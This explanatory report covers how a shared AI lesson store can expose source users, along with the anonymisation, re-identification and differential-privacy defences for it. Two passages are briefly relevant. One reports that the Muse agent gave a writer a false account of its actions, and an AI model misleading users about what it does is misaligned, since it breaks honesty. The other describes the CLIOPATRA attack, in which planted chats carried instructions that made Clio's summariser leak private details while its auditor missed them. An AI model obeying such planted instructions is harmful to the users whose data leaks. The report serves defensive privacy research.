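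*Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had not given Muse access to her other apps. The message was sent to her, so her complaint concerns what the agent could read and does not show a leak between users.

ChatGPT leaked data between users in March 2023. OpenAI said a bug in the software that fetched cached data (copies kept for quick access) sometimes sent one user's data to another. Some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The leak did not involve lessons reused from past users, and the language model played no part in choosing what to show.

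### Telling a real leak from an invented one

A language model can make up a plausible bank balance, so a recipient usually can't tell whether a surprising detail is real. The best evidence is the operator's record of what the application put in the model's context. If that record contains the balance and it belongs to another user, the application leaked it.

Without that record, the operator can search its stored data for the same detail, but some matches will be coincidences. Suppose an agent has 10 million users, each with two accounts, and each balance is equally likely to be any of the million possible amounts up to $10,000, to the cent. An invented figure for one account would match about ten users by chance, while an invented pair would match someone only about once in 100,000 tries. Finding both of the employee's figures in one other person's records would therefore be strong evidence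 of a leak, but finding only one would be very weak evidence.

The model may have paraphrased or altered something real, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that it invented the detail. A correct detail may also have come from the model's training or a web search. To test a suspected note, the operator can run the same request many times with and without that note in the context. If the detail appeared in 12 of 20 answers with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note would almost certainly be the source.

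Asking the assistant where it got a detail is an unreliable way to find the source. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*, Muse gave the writer a false account of what it was doing.

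## Rewriting a story so that it stops pointing to one person

Once a detail is removed from a lesson, the lesson can't expose it, even if access rules or labels fail. An editor, whether a person or a program, can mask a few names, reduce the whole story to a rule, or do something in between. Stronger changes protect the source user better but usually also remove something that would have helped the recipient.

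### Masking names and places

Masking tools replace names, places, dates and organisations with labels such as "PERSON". In the full version of Daniel's story, such a tool would hide his name, Ruth Kerr's name, the practice and the month. In the version that begins "A male veterinary nurse on a small island", it would probably hide little except "March". Losing the month would take nothing useful from the recipient, and the story would still fit only Daniel.

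Wen and Li compared masking with other defences on 143 of the AgentDoxx interviews, whose subjects' identities they knew. They attacked each version with 12 combinations of model and settings, 11 of which could search the web.

| Defence | People identified, average over 12 attackers | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0 |
| Names and other entities masked | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% | 1.50% |
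| Identifying passages paraphrased | 48.4% | 0.91% |
| Identifying passages redacted | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

After masking, at least one of the 12 attackers still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. For a text that many people can read, this figure matters more than the average because only one reader has to succeed.

Masking did so little because the tool, Microsoft's Presidio, looks for fixed categories of words, while most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. A job, a project and a number of years mentioned together can fit one person without any name. In an example from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), someone writes about walking over to see "this left shark thing" after their final exams. The comment includes no place name, but "left shark" is a nickname from the 2015 Super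 Bowl half-time show in Glendale, so it places the writer there that year.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. One masking tool hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but a language model could still infer about two thirds of the personal details, such as people's ages, occupations and nationalities.

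Masking can also make a text harder for a model to use. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names and similar details with consistent placeholders, so that London might become "LOC-1". Five older models typically lost less than five percentage points on school science and common sense questions, but 22 to 47 points on questions about retrieved documents. Placeholders worked better than blanking the details out, and telling the model about the anonymisation didn't help. An assistant also reads lessons as retrieved text, but the questions about retrieved documents depended on particular names and places, which a good lesson shouldn't need.

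### Why the AgentDoxx figures are not population rates

Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those in which at least one attacker had already identified the subject, so that each defence had something to prevent. As a result, the model Kimi K3 identified 97.2% of the people in this sample before any defence was applied. That is about twice its rate for AgentDoxx as a whole, which covers only people with public pages about themselves. An operator can use the table to compare defences, but not to estimate how many source users a shared store would expose.

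The sample selection may also make the defences look more effective than they are. Search agents find different things on different runs, so some of the original identifications were probably lucky. If the 75.1% comes from the runs that Wen and Li used to choose the sample, a second attack on the unaltered interviews would probably score lower too. Masking might then explain only part of the 13-point drop.

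### Paraphrase

A paraphrase of Daniel's story might begin, "One spring, a man who looked after animals on an island found that eleven vials of an anaesthetic were missing." A stranger could no longer find him by searching for his exact words, which is how Ayers and colleagues traced quoted tweets. But the paraphrase still includes his sex, his work, the island and the number of vials.

Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a paraphrasing model, which made private attributes only slightly harder to infer and made the text much less useful. In AgentDoxx, paraphrasing the masked interviews lowered the average by a further 16 points, but several attackers still identified about two thirds of the people. Paraphrasing is therefore worth adding to other changes, but it is a poor defence by itself.

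### Removing the identifying combination

Wen and Li also tried to find the passages that had revealed who people were. They gave a language model each interview, along with the attackers' searches, the results and a list of facts about the subject. The model marked the passages that contained the identifying combinations of details. Wen and Li then used its choices to train a much smaller model, which anyone can run locally, to mark such passages in other interviews.

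Redacting the passages the small model marked lowered average identification to 35.1%. Paraphrasing them instead left it at 48.4%, which suggests the facts were more revealing than the wording. Even after redaction, the most successful attacker identified 55.9% of the people.

Without the combination of details that identifies him, Daniel's story could read: "A veterinary nurse found controlled drugs missing, emailed the owner that night and lost the job within a month. The dated email helped to win a settlement." This version leaves out his sex, the island, the month, the drug and the number of vials. As calculated earlier, about 200 people in the country would fit it.

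But a colleague on Norray would still recognise Daniel. Changing "veterinary nurse" to "worker in animal care" wouldn't help much, because the colleague remembers the missing drugs. To hide him from people who know what happened, the editor has to generalise the event itself, for example to "reported a serious problem".

Each step makes the lesson somewhat less useful to the recipient. "Within a month" still shows that the dismissal came soon after the report, but someone who lost their own job after nine days can no longer see how closely the cases match. A recipient who also works with controlled drugs can't tell from "a serious problem" that the lesson came from a similar workplace.

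*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes INTACT, a method for deciding how far to generalise each sensitive phrase in a text. A language model proposes five true replacements for the phrase, ordered from specific to general, then makes five guesses at the original from each replacement in context. INTACT keeps the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong, or uses a category label if there is none. On court judgments, it kept the most specific of the five replacements for 53% of phrases and used a category label for about 22%.

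This preserves more meaning than deleting every phrase, but it only tests whether someone can recover a particular phrase. A reader who can't guess "Norray" from "a small island" might still recognise Daniel from the rest of the story, so an editor also has to test the story as a whole.

### False details

Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones of the same type, which lowered the average identification rate to 34.2%, the lowest for any change to the text. At least one of the 12 attackers still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews (69%). Sometimes the edit had missed another passage that gave away the same fact. Several attackers also noticed contradictions, dismissed them as transcript errors and kept the candidate who fitted everything else.

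False details can mislead recipients. Suppose an editor disguises Daniel's story by changing the time between his report and his dismissal from nine days to five months. A recipient dismissed five months after making a report might conclude that the delay hardly matters, when Daniel's evidence was persuasive because the gap was short. A note that some details have been changed would be more honest, and journal editors expect one for altered cases. But anyone trying to identify Daniel would then know to ignore the details that don't fit.

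A false story can also describe somebody real. Suppose the editor turns Daniel into a male dental nurse in a small northern town, and 30 people in the country fit that description. If one in a hundred of them has lost a job over missing drugs, the chance that the story fits at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. That nurse's colleagues could then believe he had complained about his employer to an AI assistant. Wen and Li warn that sending an attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm to that person instead of preventing it.

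Pilán and colleagues provide the best evidence that true generalisations can do nearly as well. They compared INTACT's generalisations with replacements that GPT-3.5 invented through Presidio. A human judge rated 93.2% of INTACT's replacements as truthful, but only 19.7% of the invented ones. The invented replacements turned Turkish, Polish and British defendants into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans.

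In a privacy test on 127 judgments, an attacking model identified the right person in 15 when phrases were replaced with invented ones, 16 when they were replaced with INTACT's, and 14 when they were deleted. The attacker was a small model without web search, so a modern agent might find a larger difference. But protecting one more person in 127 is a weak reason to give recipients a false account.

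### Composites and bare rules

A composite merges several people's cases into one story. Suppose the assistant had also helped a carer who reported missing medicines and a warehouse clerk who reported faked safety checks, who both lost their jobs. An editor could write, "A worker reported a serious problem by email, lost their job within weeks and used the dated email to win a settlement."

This protects Daniel only if the composite leaves out what was distinctive about his case. If it keeps the island and the ketamine and takes only the ending from the others, his colleagues will still recognise him. They may also believe things about him that were true of somebody else. For example, if the carer had been off work with depression and the composite mentioned it, Daniel's colleagues could conclude that he had been ill.

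Composites can also mislead by combining the most helpful parts of different cases. If only Daniel won a settlement, the composite leaves out two failures. It would be more accurate to write, "Three workers reported serious problems by email and then lost their jobs. One used the dated email to win a settlement." A recipient could also judge their own chances better from this version.

The bare rule, to report a serious problem in writing and keep a dated copy, mentions no one, so it doesn't point to Daniel unless the line stating when it applies includes his details. But the recipient can no longer see that the advice once worked, or that Daniel lost his job despite following it. Someone deciding whether to report a problem at all might need to know that.

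None of these rewriting experiments tested composites or bare rules. The argument that composites and bare rules are safe relies on checking which details remain, so an assessor would still need to measure how often readers recognise someone from them.

### Repeated attack and revision

Editors can easily overlook an identifying detail, particularly when it consists of several harmless phrases. Staab and colleagues therefore used one language model to attack the text and another to revise it, in a loop with four steps:

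1. The attacker reads the text and infers what it can about the author's age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth, giving its reasons.
2. The editor model rewrites the passages that supported those inferences.
3. The attacker reads only the new version and tries again.
4. The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of these attributes, or after a set number of rounds.

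With Daniel's story, the attacker would begin with "male", "veterinary nurse" and "small island". After the editor removed those, the attacker might still infer from the ketamine and the owner-run practice that Daniel worked with animals. The editor could then remove those clues in the next round.

The researchers tested the loop on comments from 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% from comments masked by a commercial tool, and 41.6% from comments that had gone through five rounds of the loop. When the editor ran for five rounds without the attacker's feedback, GPT-4's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with it.

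These figures measure guesses about attributes, and some attributes reveal far more than others. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city only 1.3% of the time but still got the country right 46.1% of the time. Daniel would be much easier to identify from his island than from his country, which would narrow the search very little.

People who compared the texts rated how well each method preserved meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking scored 0.47, while the loop scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 by the third, so running extra rounds just to be safe loses some of the meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method. As its five levels of protection became stricter, correct inferences and usefulness both declined.

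### What later versions of the loop changed

Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, introduced RUPTA, which adds a check on usefulness. One model makes a fixed number of guesses at the private information. If the right answer is among them, the model explains which clues gave it away, and an editor model removes those clues. Another model scores how well the text still supports a chosen task. If P is the privacy score and U the usefulness score, RUPTA prefers text a to text b when

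P(a) > P(b), or P(a) = P(b) and U(a) > U(b).

Once the right answer no longer appears among the guesses, the editor model tries to improve usefulness without lowering the privacy score.

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a text so that an attacker guesses a personal attribute wrongly. To hide that someone has a middle income, for example, it adds hints of a low one. It stops once the attacker guesses wrongly, and more than 80% of the texts needed only one rewrite. On synthetic conversations, correct inferences fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with a fall to 43.2% when the same team ran the loop from Staab and colleagues.

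A model judging usefulness gave the rewritten text lower scores because the added hints were invented. Frikha and colleagues reply that the person who wrote the text wants those hints there. That is reasonable when people disguise their own posts, but someone who receives a lesson and believes it is a true account hasn't agreed to be deceived.

Yang and colleagues compared the three methods on Reddit comments, using GPT-4 for each. To measure usefulness, they checked whether a separate program could still predict the writer's occupation.

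| Version of the text | Private attributes inferred | Occupation classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Loop from Staab and colleagues | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| IncogniText | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| RUPTA | 35.8% | 35.8% |

The methods protected privacy about equally well, but RUPTA kept far more of the useful information. It had the advantage that the information to keep was specified beforehand. An editor of lessons can gain the same advantage by first deciding what the recipient needs. For Daniel's lesson, the editor would keep the point that a dated report is valuable and could remove his occupation.

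### Results against agents that search the web

The tests of these methods used attackers that could not search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested rewriting on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that a search agent had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Three search agents then tried to reidentify the source of each rewritten interview.

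They also introduced their own method, AURA. It first runs a search attack on the original interview to find which kinds of detail identify the interviewee, such as a research area or a set of software tools. It then runs the loop on those details as well as the usual eight attributes. AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed, writes several new replacements for only those passages, and chooses the version that leaks least. If two versions leak equally, it keeps the more useful one.

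| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Loop from Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1% |

The detailed instructions were to generalise identifying details and keep everything else as intact as possible. They led to more identifications than a brief request to remove sensitive information, so a careful prompt doesn't remove the need to test the rewritten story by trying to identify the person in it. Adapting AURA to each person also made a difference. With only the usual eight attributes, the agents identified between 3 and 14 people.

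"Information kept" measures how many pairs of facts a model could still recover, each linking a detail of the person's background to something they said about using AI. The adapted versions of AURA kept 96 to 98% of what people had said about AI when that was measured separately. The rewriting therefore removed much more about who the people were than about what they had learned, which is what an editor of lessons wants.

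In one example, a fictional physicist's account of measuring weak fields with "tabletop interferometry" became "scientific research that involves studying noise". The new description would be detailed enough for a lesson about checking AI-written code, but it would not help a colleague with a faulty instrument.

As with the AgentDoxx defence results, the team chose interviews that an agent could already link to someone, so these results don't estimate rates for the wider population. With only 53 interviews, even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The researchers again relied on their own judgement of who the interviewees were. AURA also needs a search agent to attack the original text, so an operator using it on private conversations could send details from them to an outside search service.

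A loop that protects one person may protect others less well. Oh and colleagues set the loop to protect the person bringing the case in a set of court judgments. With one model, it protected 47.2% of that person's details but 36.2% of the details about everyone in the judgment. The gap didn't appear in online posts averaging 260 characters, which are closer in length to a lesson. An editor should still run the attack for Ruth Kerr as well as for Daniel.

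### Telling the model not to identify anyone

Wen and Li also left the 143 interviews unchanged and told the attacking models not to work out who anyone was. The average identification rate fell to 21.6%, lower than after any of their changes to the text. But the text still contained every clue. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can omit the instruction, and a colleague could still recognise the story.

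Results also varied widely between models. With the instruction, two models never gave the right name, while GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting identified 58.0% of the people, compared with 61.5% without it. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

Withholding a name often didn't protect the person. The models declined to name anyone in 989 of 1,716 attempts, but in 58% of those attempts they still gave a substantial description. One model described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named both of the person's institutions, which would probably be enough for a reader to identify them. In 37% of the attempts without a name, the right name had appeared in the model's search results.

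An operator can give this instruction to its own assistant to reduce the chance that it identifies a source user while helping someone else. The instruction doesn't protect the lesson itself, so the operator should still edit the text.

### An order of work

An editor or automated rewriter could combine these methods as follows:

1. Write the bare rule before editing the story. Add a detail from the story only if it would change what a recipient does. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) criticises systems that apply one fixed strategy to every use, and a lesson about dismissal needs different details from one about software.
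2. List everyone whom the story describes, including people who never used the assistant. Collect any other lessons from the same source user, so that the check covers what they reveal together.
3. Remove direct identifiers with a masking tool, then look for combinations that the tool can't see. Delete each detail that the recipient doesn't need and replace the others with true but broader wording. Avoid false details, and report several cases as several cases.
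4. Reword any distinctive phrases from the conversation, including in the title and the description that the system uses for retrieval.
5. Attack the result twice, once as a stranger who can search the web and once as a colleague who knows the workplace and remembers what happened. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small model to rewrite, attack and judge usefulness, so an operator could do much of this without sending private text elsewhere. Such a model can't replace the web search.
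6. Compare the attacker's guesses with the original before cutting more. *GuardianAgent* (2026) ignores guesses that share no significant word with the original, so that a confident but wrong guess doesn't make the text vaguer for no reason. This can also miss a correct guess in different words, so someone who can see the original should check the meaning.
7. Set a limit on the number of rounds, but don't treat reaching it as a pass. The method in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) stops when the attacker's confidence is low, when a round changes nothing or after five rounds. Only low confidence suggests that the text has become safer. If the loop stops for either of the other reasons, share only the bare rule or discard the lesson.
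8. Compare the final text with the original for accuracy. Check that it doesn't claim more success than the source user had, and that a recipient could still act on it.

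## Sharing only what many users support, and the limits of differential privacy

An editor who rewrites one person's story can test it only against the attacks they think of. An operator can avoid much of that work by sharing a lesson only when conversations from at least k different users support it, with k fixed in advance. If k is 20, the lesson that serious problems should be reported in writing would soon qualify, because many people learn it. Only Daniel's conversations support the story of the nurse and the missing ketamine, so it would stay private.

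A lesson that many people support has to be fairly general, but it can still be useful. Yao and colleagues had agents share accounts of how they solved problems, then compared several ways of combining those accounts. Agents completed 92.2% of new office and research tasks with a library merged from all the agents' accounts, compared with 76.9% with the unmerged accounts, which contained about 14 times as much text. Merging each agent's accounts separately gave 77.4%, so most of the gain came from combining different agents' experience. The merging step didn't require a lesson to have a minimum number of supporters, and lessons from benchmark tasks may generalise more easily than lessons from personal problems.

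### Minimum group sizes in Clio

Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented system that uses a minimum of this kind. It summarises how people use Claude and doesn't pass lessons between users, but it also has to turn private conversations into text that strangers can read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and tries to leave out private details.
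2. The software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model describes each remaining cluster, again with an instruction to omit private information.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Without the minimum number of accounts, one user with many conversations could fill a cluster alone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues didn't claim a formal privacy guarantee, which they considered difficult for a system that produces such rich text. They also warned that a cluster could reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any one member.

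Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description had kept distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

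### Colleagues, fake accounts and successive releases

Many accounts can describe the same event. Suppose k is 10 and twelve people at Norray Vets ask the assistant about Daniel's dismissal. The story passes the threshold, although it is about one man. A higher k would block it, but if a newspaper reported the case, hundreds of people might ask about it. The operator could count workplaces or towns instead of accounts, but it would have to know where every user works or lives.

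Some of the supporters may also be fake. If k is 20, an attacker can open 19 accounts and use each to tell a story like the one they think Daniel told. If a lesson on that subject then appears, someone else must have told a similar story. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used this idea to attack a local copy of Clio. Their planted chats also contained instructions that led the summarising model to include private details.

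They hid invented medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew each person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named an illness for 65 of 100 people, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. When it ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker named 17 illnesses, all correctly.

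A larger pool of chats gave more protection but didn't stop the attack. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version still found 2% of the illnesses without a mistake. In a smaller test across all the models, the attack extracted an illness from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditing model that does Clio's final check flagged none of them.

Anthropic considers it impractical to attack its research programme with planted chats. An attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic would sample conversations or what the researchers would ask, and the chats would have to be picked at random and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn the details of a study beforehand. A shared store that learned continuously would be easier to attack in one respect, because the attacker could keep asking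 the assistant questions until the lesson appeared.

Comparing two releases can also expose someone. Suppose the store shows how many people support each lesson, and one number falls from 41 to 40 on the day Daniel deletes his account. Anyone who knows about the deletion can guess that he was one of the 41. Hiding small numbers doesn't always help. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, so a reader can work out that the remaining one was high.

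Anthropic doesn't consider comparing its studies an effective way to identify people, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time, as a shared store that updates daily from the same users would.

### What differential privacy promises

Fake accounts and comparisons both work against a fixed minimum number of users because one person can determine whether the minimum is met. Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness to put a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

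Imagine that an operator builds the shared store twice, once with Daniel's data and once without. For any possible output, let p be its probability with his data and q its probability without. Differential privacy requires

p ≤ e^ε·q + δ,

and the same with p and q exchanged. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use this standard definition, in which "output" can also mean a whole class of results, such as every version of the store that mentions ketamine. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times likelier Daniel's data can make an output, and delta (δ) allows a small extra probability on top. Smaller values are stricter.

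The table shows what some values of ε permit, ignoring δ. The last column is for an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that Daniel had contributed, and then saw the output that most strongly suggests he did.

| ε | Times likelier an output can become | Highest chance the observer can then assign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

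The differential privacy guarantee covers only what Daniel's own data adds. If thousands of conversations show that people who report missing drugs often lose their jobs, a reader may conclude that Daniel's job is at risk. The reader would have learned the same thing even if Daniel had never used the assistant.

### Why a true one-person story cannot pass

Now take as the output a store containing the story of a nurse who found eleven vials missing and lost his job nine days later. If only Daniel told the assistant about this, the story could not arise without him. Then q is 0, and

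p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ.

The operator may therefore release the story with a probability of at most δ, however large ε is. A typical δ is one in a million, so in practice the story never appears. No algorithm can avoid this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. An operator that wants recipients to read what really happened to Daniel must protect him in another way, such as by rewriting the story.

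A language model could invent the same story by chance, so q may be slightly above 0. If that chance is one in a trillion and ε is 1, the limit rises by less than three in a trillion. But e²⁵ is about 72 billion, so with ε at 25 the limit would be about 7%, and with ε at 30 there would be no limit.

A general lesson doesn't have this problem. If 10,000 people support the rule about dated reports, removing Daniel leaves 9,999, and the store will almost certainly contain the rule either way.

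The operator should set δ far below one divided by the number of source users. If a million people each told one story, and the operator released each story with a probability of one in a million, it would expect to release one of them.

### Adding noise to the count

The simplest way to apply this to lessons is to add random noise to the number of users who support each lesson and release the lesson only if the noisy number reaches a threshold. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* traces the method to 2009, when researchers used it to decide which queries from a search engine's logs were safe to publish.

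Suppose each user can support one lesson, ε is 1 and the threshold is 20. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, in which large values are exponentially rare. For a lesson with n supporters, where n is no more than 20, the probability of release is

½e^−(20 − n).

| Supporters | Probability of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 in a billion |
| 12 | 0.017% |
| 15 | 0.34% |
| 19 | 18% |
| 20 | 50% |
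| 25 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 99.998% |

The first row gives this method's δ, since a lesson with one supporter cannot appear without that person. The proof in *DP-SIPS* (2023) also uses the threshold to limit the chance of releasing something that only one person holds, and the noise to hide each person's effect on everything else. Even if a million people each had a unique story, the expected number released would be only 0.0028.

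The noise also weakens the attack with 19 fake accounts. The lesson would appear half the time if Daniel was the twentieth supporter and 18% of the time if he wasn't. An attacker who was 50% sure that Daniel was a supporter would become 73% sure after seeing the lesson, but would have become certain under a fixed minimum.

Under this protection, a lesson with 15 genuine supporters hardly ever appears, so people with unusual problems get less help. If each user could support ten lessons, the noise would have to be ten times as large, and the operator would have to raise the threshold from 20 to about 214 to keep the same δ.

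The operator must also set the threshold without looking at the private data. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a system that fixes the threshold at 50 before processing about 2,000 records in ten clusters, and publishes nothing about a cluster that falls short. If an operator lowered the threshold because a promising lesson had just missed it, that decision would depend on people's conversations.

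### Protecting the wording as well

A noisy count hides whether Daniel supported a lesson, but it doesn't change the lesson's text. Suppose 30 people support the rule about reporting in writing, and the distilling model illustrates it with a detail from Daniel's data, eleven missing vials of ketamine. The lesson would almost always pass, and the detail would be shared with it. The probability of that wording is high with his data and 0 without it, which violates the differential privacy guarantee even though the operator counted the supporters correctly.

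Even a single word in a published list might reveal that a specific person was in the data, if the word is odd enough. *Plume* (2022) gives the example of "kasagna".

One solution is to write a list of possible lessons in advance and let conversations only vote for them. The wording then owes nothing to any user, but the store can never contain a lesson that nobody anticipated. Urania, which Liu and colleagues at Google built as a differentially private counterpart to Clio, fixes only the vocabulary:

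1. A model summarises each conversation, and the software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A clustering method with added noise chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips small clusters. In the others, a model picks up to five words for each sampled conversation from a preset list of about 200, and the software adds noise to the word counts.
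4. A model writes the description from the most common words without seeing any conversation.

The last model can't copy Daniel's phrases because it never receives them. Unlike Clio, Urania therefore doesn't rely on a model obeying an instruction to leave out private details. The word list can come from public chats or be selected with differential privacy.

Each stage's ε adds to the total. Liu and colleagues ran Urania at several settings and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. The totals below include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the word list.

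| Total ε | Topic overlap with the simplified Clio |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.078 |

At the strictest setting, Urania lost more than 90% of topics, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering drops certain kinds of conversation more than others, but they couldn't tell which. If a shared store behaved like this, the first lessons to disappear might well be those for people with uncommon problems.

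The quality of the text is harder to judge. A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but it scored both below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference is weak evidence that either would help anyone.

Google now describes Urania as the method behind *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people use AI to make and edit images. The study states that summaries will not contain personal data even if the keywords do. Differential privacy cannot guarantee this, since a private detail that many people mention may still get through.

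Unlike a list of topics, a lesson also has to connect facts about the same people. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with strict guarantees, reports that existing work mostly releases counts for one attribute at a time. Such counts could show that many people reported a problem at work and that many lost their jobs, but not whether those who reported problems were the ones who lost their jobs, which a recipient needs to know.

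### How repeated releases add up

An operator that rebuilds the shared store from private conversations every day gives an observer a new chance to learn about Daniel each time. If each release has an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 36.5 after a year. A more careful calculation, called advanced composition, gives a lower total in exchange for a small addition to δ. For T releases with an epsilon of ε₀ each and an added delta of δ′, the formula that Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, use is

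ε = Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

With 365 releases and an added delta of one in a million, the two terms are 3.8 and 10.0, so ε is about 13.9. That is much lower than 36.5, but it still allows an output to be about a million times more likely with Daniel's data than without it. At this setting, the formula gives a lower total than simple addition only from about the 35th release onward.

Both totals assume that Daniel's data goes into every release. If the operator used his conversations on only one day, his total would stay at 0.1. Random sampling also limits the total. In an experiment in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), each release drew on a random tenth of the users, and ε rose from 1.345 after one release to 2.000 after six, compared with 8.07 if 1.345 were added six times. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023) describes how a system that publishes from a constant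 stream of data can also raise its threshold slowly as the number of releases grows.

After a lesson's release, the assistant can retrieve it for a million recipients, translate it or shorten it without any further loss of privacy, provided that it doesn't consult the private conversations again. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, stress that any new use of private data requires a new accounting of privacy loss. An operator can therefore protect source users by rebuilding the library monthly instead of daily, though the assistant will learn more slowly.

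### One person in many records, one event in many people's

An ε of 1 can refer to one conversation or to everything one user has ever typed, and the second is a much stronger promise. Urania protects one conversation. If Daniel discussed his dismissal in ten conversations, removing one of them would leave the other nine. Lin, Wang and Zhang give the general conversion for a fact that appears in k records: ε becomes kε, and δ becomes

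δ(1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(k − 1)ε).

If Daniel has ten records, and the guarantee for each record has an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, then the guarantee for Daniel himself has an ε of 10 and a δ of 1.3%. This is the worst case, and a particular method may do better. If the operator's noisy count were of conversations instead of users, 20 conversations from Daniel alone would reach the threshold, and the store would release his story half the time. Counting each user once prevents this, and *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the problem in terms of users for that reason.

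Protecting users instead of conversations still doesn't cover what other people say about them. In 2022, Brown and colleagues made this point about training language models. People share each other's secrets, so deleting everything a person wrote doesn't delete everything written about them. If 30 people on Norray asked the assistant about Daniel's dismissal, the noisy count would release the story almost every time, whether or not he was one of them. The guarantee would hold because p and q would be nearly equal, even though recipients would read about him.

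Ruth Kerr is in a worse position. If she has never used the assistant, there is no data from her to remove, so p and q are always the same. Any method therefore satisfies the definition for her, including one that publishes her name.

The operator could try to treat all conversations about one event as a single unit, so that the twelve colleagues counted once. But a model would first have to detect that twelve differently worded conversations were about the same dismissal, and the guarantee would fail if it missed any of them.

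### Private examples and artificial ones

An operator can also leave the private conversations unchanged and protect the answers. In-context learning puts examples in a model's context for it to imitate, and private in-context learning limits how much any one example can change the answer. Romijnders and colleagues list a use very close to a shared store, in which a model is given past customers' interactions and helps a new customer without leaking the others' details.

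*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* summarises two early methods. Wu and colleagues split the private examples into separate groups, have the model answer once with each group, and combine the answers in a noisy vote. Daniel's example is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. Tang and colleagues instead have a model write artificial examples, adding noise as it generates each token (a word or part of one). The assistant can then reuse these examples freely.

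Methods that protect each token have difficulty with long text, because every token adds to the privacy loss. A one-word answer needs one private choice, but a paragraph of advice may need a hundred or more. An invented story about a dismissal could still teach a recipient to keep dated copies, although the assistant would have to say that it was invented.

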